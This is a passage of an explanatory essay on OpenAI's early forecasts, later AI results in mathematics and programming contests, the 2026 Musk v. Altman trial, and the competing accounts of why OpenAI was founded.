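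| Convincing chatbots, but none that pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Partly | Convincing since 2022; one passed a version of the test in 2025 |
| A real chance of AGI, with the right algorithm | 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | No | Most researchers think AGI does not exist yet |
| AGI for less than $10 billion of hardware | No date | | Undecided, but probably too low |

The forecast about adversarial examples failed first. Eight days after the memo, Sutskever reported that OpenAI had made one that fooled a camera from every angle. OpenAI was also overconfident about safety in general. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still listed aligning very intelligent systems among the challenges ahead.

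Robotics was nearly as disappointing. In June 2017 Sutskever promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or roll a pair of balls. OpenAI showed a hand solving the cube in October 2019, but it solved only about a fifth of the hardest scrambles, and by 2021 the company had closed its robotics team. OpenAI reported in 2018 that its five-player Dota system played 180 years of games a day. A real hand can't practise that fast, and a simulated hand doesn't behave exactly like a real one.

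In mathematics, AI was late but went much further than the memo. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ can be 0.014. It was a general-purpose model without special training in mathematics, and OpenAI calls this the first prominent open problem that AI solved on its own. (A program had settled the more obscure Robbins conjecture in 1996, but by searching through logical steps rather than by learning.)

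An OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that two groups of specialists confirmed within a day that it is correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Sutskever's date for a first theorem was six years too early, a much smaller error than Tao's.

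Programming contests followed a similar course. In 2024 an OpenAI system finished in the middle of the field at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for school students. A year later it came sixth, behind five of the 330 human entrants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In December 2025 a program from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat more than 800 people in an AtCoder contest, but CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier ones.

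In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of AtCoder's world finals. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), people probably won't have another realistic chance of beating the best models. A different system then scored 535.4 out of 600 at that summer's informatics olympiad, compared with 498.27 for the best human (Ginsburg, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*).

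Of the expectations that weren't met, the one about chatbots came closest. GPT-3 became available to some developers a month before the deadline and could hold a plausible conversation for a while, but it easily lost track of it. Sutskever was also right that no chatbot would pass the Turing test by 2020. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that people who chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time.

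The forecast about AGI had two steps. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use enough compute for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a simulated world of competing agents. The earliest dates for AGI were therefore 2023 to 2025, at a time when the typical machine learning researcher said about 2060. Neither forecast looks accurate now, since the researchers' median has moved to the early 2040s. Altman's 2015 estimate that superhuman AI was "probably still decades away" has held up better. In December 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was almost certain to build superintelligence within ten years, or up to two decades after his first estimate.

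Sutskever's $10 billion figure is harder to judge, because he did not say whether he meant one machine or all the hardware used along the way. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Much of that pays for answering users' questions rather than for research, but AI companies have already spent far more than $10 billion on hardware without producing a system that most researchers accept as AGI.

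Sutskever no longer seems to think hardware is the main thing missing. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that he called the ability of language models to generalise "inadequate". In 2017, he had listed coping with situations unlike those in training as one of the missing ideas, and he expected that enough compute would lead researchers to it.

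## Disputed accounts of why OpenAI was founded

In April and May 2026, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all testified about OpenAI's origins before a federal jury in Oakland, California. Musk said that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had insulted him, while Altman said that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI. The jury didn't have to decide who was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late. The founders' emails from 2015 support parts of both accounts. They also suggest that Altman would probably have started some kind of AI laboratory without Musk, though a much smaller one.

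### What the founders said under oath

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to run OpenAI as a charity, and Microsoft of helping them. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all had a lot at stake. Musk runs a rival AI company, xAI. Brockman's shares in OpenAI are worth about $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion, and Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect stake through YC, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). They were also recalling conversations from more than ten years earlier, so their emails are usually better evidence than their testimony.

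Roytburg reported that Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". This can't be the whole explanation, because Altman proposed the laboratory in a May 2015 email that did not mention Page. The quarrel might still explain why Musk agreed to Altman's five-part plan in June, but not if it took place at Musk's birthday party that July.

Musk also told the jury that AI might end up "killing us all" if people who wanted to profit from it were in charge, though he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He said he could have started OpenAI as a business but specifically chose a charity. The articles of incorporation, filed the week OpenAI was announced in 2015, describe a corporation "organized exclusively for charitable purposes", according to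 The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The objection in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, that the word "charity" does not appear in the announcement, is therefore weak.

Musk's own emails are a bigger problem for him. In November 2015 he briefly preferred an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-chip company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because DeepMind was moving very fast and OpenAI lacked urgency. He testified that he had never objected to a for-profit arm, as long as it had a profit limit and closed once someone had "figured out" AGI (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). He seems to have cared about the nonprofit, but less than about catching up with DeepMind.

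Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to Associated Press' *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). His June 2015 plan did give the hard decisions to five people, and that December he told Steven Levy he feared a single AI much more powerful than all the others. But when he first wrote to Musk, he said he was worried about Google. The exhibit that best matches his testimony dates from September 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They were then arguing with Musk over who would run a for-profit OpenAI, and that argument may partly shape how Altman now remembers 2015.

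Altman also said he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). This fits Brockman's recollection that the guests at the Menlo Park dinner concluded only that catching up was not clearly impossible.

Brockman testified that he told Altman he was thinking of "doing an AI thing", that Altman said he was too, and that they kept in touch (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Brockman had told much the same story in an essay years before anyone sued, which makes it more credible than most of what the jury heard. He also testified that Musk came to the dinner an hour late, and that Altman was around much more than Musk in the early days.

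Brockman and Musk disagreed about who recruited Sutskever. Musk claimed a central role, but Brockman said that he had done it himself. He said that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, and finally accepted by text message just before the announcement (Local News Matters). The emails from that morning support Brockman's account of the last step, because Musk was still asking Altman whether Sutskever had firmly agreed. They don't show who had done most to persuade Sutskever before then.

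Sutskever told the court that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google. OpenAI's standard salary after its first pay rise was $275,000, less than 5% of that, although OpenAI soon paid him far more. He denied that anyone had promised that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. In early texts to Brockman, he worried that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and make the work very stressful, and that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it".

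### The verdict

On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*). He filed in August 2024, so the cut-off dates for these claims were August 2021 and August 2022. The cut-off date for a third claim was November 2021 (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)).

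Musk said he did not understand what OpenAI was becoming until 2023, but the exhibits made this hard to believe. Altman sent him the terms for investors in a for-profit OpenAI in August 2018 and a draft announcement of the for-profit in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", eleven months before the earliest cut-off date.

The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because whether he sued in time is a question of fact. (The Ninth Circuit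 appeal that International Business Times reported that summer belongs to a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.)

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes. The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had made Musk a binding promise and, if so, whether they had broken it. Even a ruling on those points would have been weak evidence of why they started OpenAI, since people can make the same promise for different reasons.

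### Deep learning

Press reports of the testimony cover Google, control and money much more than deep learning. That may only reflect what the lawyers asked, because a dispute about promises did not depend on whether neural networks worked. Brockman had taught himself deep learning before joining in 2015, and both versions of the announcement presented the technique as a reason for ambition.

In their documents from that year, none of the founders infers from it that AGI was near, and their strong belief in scale seems to have come later, except in Sutskever's case. Brockman testified that OpenAI's first Dota program, in 2017, trained on 16 processor cores, and that the team then doubled the cores every week and the program got twice as good. He said they kept expecting this to stop, but it never did.

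If AlexNet alone had been missing from the results of 2012, someone would probably still have started OpenAI, perhaps a year or two later. Deep networks had already beaten the older speech recognisers, the Lugano group had already won contests with convolutional networks on GPUs, and someone else would soon have tried the same method on ImageNet.

If deep learning had failed on ordinary photographs, OpenAI would very likely not have been founded. Google would have had no reason to pay $44 million for three Toronto researchers, and much less reason to buy DeepMind, whose Atari program ran on Krizhevsky's code. Altman would still have had Bostrom's book and his idea that intelligence might come from one simple algorithm, but no laboratory to compete with and few researchers to hire. Deep learning's success was therefore close to a necessary condition for OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why these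 particular people started a laboratory in 2015, since everyone else in Silicon Valley could read the same papers.

### Google and DeepMind

Fear of Google is the motive best supported by the documents. Altman gave this reason in his first email, and Musk returned to it in his messages over the next three years. When Musk left OpenAI to build AGI at Tesla, he told Brockman that what mattered most was a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Tesla is a car company with shareholders, so OpenAI's nonprofit status was probably not his main concern.

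If Google had never bought DeepMind, Google would still have employed Hinton, Sutskever and the team behind the cat experiment, so Altman could have sent Musk the same email. But Musk might well have answered differently. He had invested in DeepMind to monitor it and had tried to stop the sale. If DeepMind had stayed independent, he would have kept some influence there and had less reason to fund a competitor. If Facebook had won the bidding, the founders would probably have written much the same emails about Zuckerberg.

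The purchase therefore probably had more effect on how ambitious OpenAI was than on whether it was founded. Altman had been looking for AGI projects to fund since 2014, and he and Brockman both wanted to work on AI. Without an obvious rival, they might have set up a research group of the size YC Research usually planned, and would have had less need to announce a billion dollars in funding.

### Safety and the nonprofit

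Musk's private messages suggest that his fear of AI was sincere. In November 2015 he offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla, writing that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief". In April 2016, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early supercomputer, he described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI and said he hoped they were not "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

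But fear of AI is not by itself a reason to build it. In January 2015 Musk had responded to the same fear by funding academic research on safety. To justify a new laboratory, the founders also needed Altman's premise that nobody could stop the development of AI and that Google would otherwise develop it first.

The exhibits also identify Hassabis as the person who warned Musk in January 2016 about giving AI away. He objected that Musk and Altman were praising open-sourcing as if it were a cure-all, called the approach "actually very dangerous", and linked to Scott Alexander's essay. As a competitor, he had an interest in discouraging them, but his objection was reasonable. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that openness helped with recruitment for now, which shows that competition for staff already affected how the founders thought about safety.

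Stuart Russell, who testified as an expert for Musk, said that AGI's economic value gives companies a huge incentive to be first, that safety may then come second, and that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". A nonprofit removes the profit incentive but still has to keep up with its rivals.

The best explanation of why OpenAI was a nonprofit is that its founders were concerned about safety and expected to do only research. Without the concern about safety, Altman could have funded an AI startup, as he had funded Helion to work on fusion, and Musk would have had little reason to join.

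### Ambition, Y Combinator and Musk's money

YC gave OpenAI much of its early practical support. Altman offered Musk the use of YC's building, lawyers and stock. OpenAI was slow to get its own tax-exempt status, so Musk's first donations went through YC's nonprofit, YC Org. In July 2016 Musk complained that he was "a little worried that it is being managed as an extension of Y Combinator".

The evidence that the founders hoped to get rich dates from after OpenAI's founding. In August 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Musk's lawyer emphasized this entry at the trial, but in 2015 the staff had no shares in OpenAI that could have made them billionaires, and Sutskever was taking a large pay cut. The ambition the founders showed in 2015 was mostly to do something historic.

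It is harder to say what would have happened without Musk. Altman testified that Musk supplied only 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. If Musk gave $38 million, the total was 38 / 0.28 ≈ $136 million, which agrees well with OpenAI's own figures. But Musk's money came early, when OpenAI had little else. The yearly figures come from an email by his money manager and from OpenAI's tax returns:

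| Period | Given by Musk | OpenAI's income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $15.4 million | About $13 million |
| 2017 | $16 million by August | About $33 million |
| 2015 to 2020 | About $38 million | About $136 million |

Musk apparently gave more in 2016 than the total income OpenAI reported on its tax return, probably because some of his money went through YC Org. He paid for most of OpenAI's first year and about half of its second. In February 2016, Altman planned to contribute $10 million a year, but he testified that he gave $3.75 million when OpenAI started, plus stakes worth "a multiple of that" for employees. Brockman pledged $100,000 in a 2015 email to help attract other donors (TechCentral.ie), and he told the court that he had invested nothing.

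Altman and Brockman would probably have gone ahead without Musk. Altman had already set aside $10 million of his own money for YC Research, nearly enough for OpenAI's first year of spending. But they would have found it harder to outbid DeepMind and Facebook, and might have lost Sutskever, who admired Musk as an entrepreneur despite his worries about working with him. Altman told Musk in a February 2023 text that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without him (Fortune, 2026). The text is not very strong evidence, because Altman was trying to placate Musk, who was attacking him in public. But in court, where Altman had good reason to play down Musk's role, he still called Musk a "critical contributor".

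### Hagey and Hao on Altman's motives

Two books published in May 2025 differ on how far to trust Altman's account of his motives. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, interviewed Altman and his family for *The Optimist*. She portrays him as a dealmaker with an almost religious faith in technological progress, and OpenAI as a natural result of that faith and of the ambitions he brought to YC. Karen Hao, who had profiled OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review* in 2020, wrote *Empire of AI* without the company's cooperation. She accepts that the mission may have been sincere at first, but argues that it became a very effective way to gather money, talent and power. She also suggests that Altman won Musk over by repeating Musk's own language about the dangers of AI. Musk made a similar accusation in his lawsuit, but the jury never considered it.

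Hao's suggestion is consistent with the dates. Altman began to write about AI as a danger only in early 2015, after Musk had done so in public. But both men had read Bostrom by then, and some of the people who read Altman's drafts, such as Amodei and Muehlhauser, did not need Musk to tell them about the danger. Altman had also been interested in AI before he was alarmed by it, and in 2014 he had asked for AI startups and looked for AGI projects. He may have chosen his words to suit Musk in 2015, but he probably believed them.
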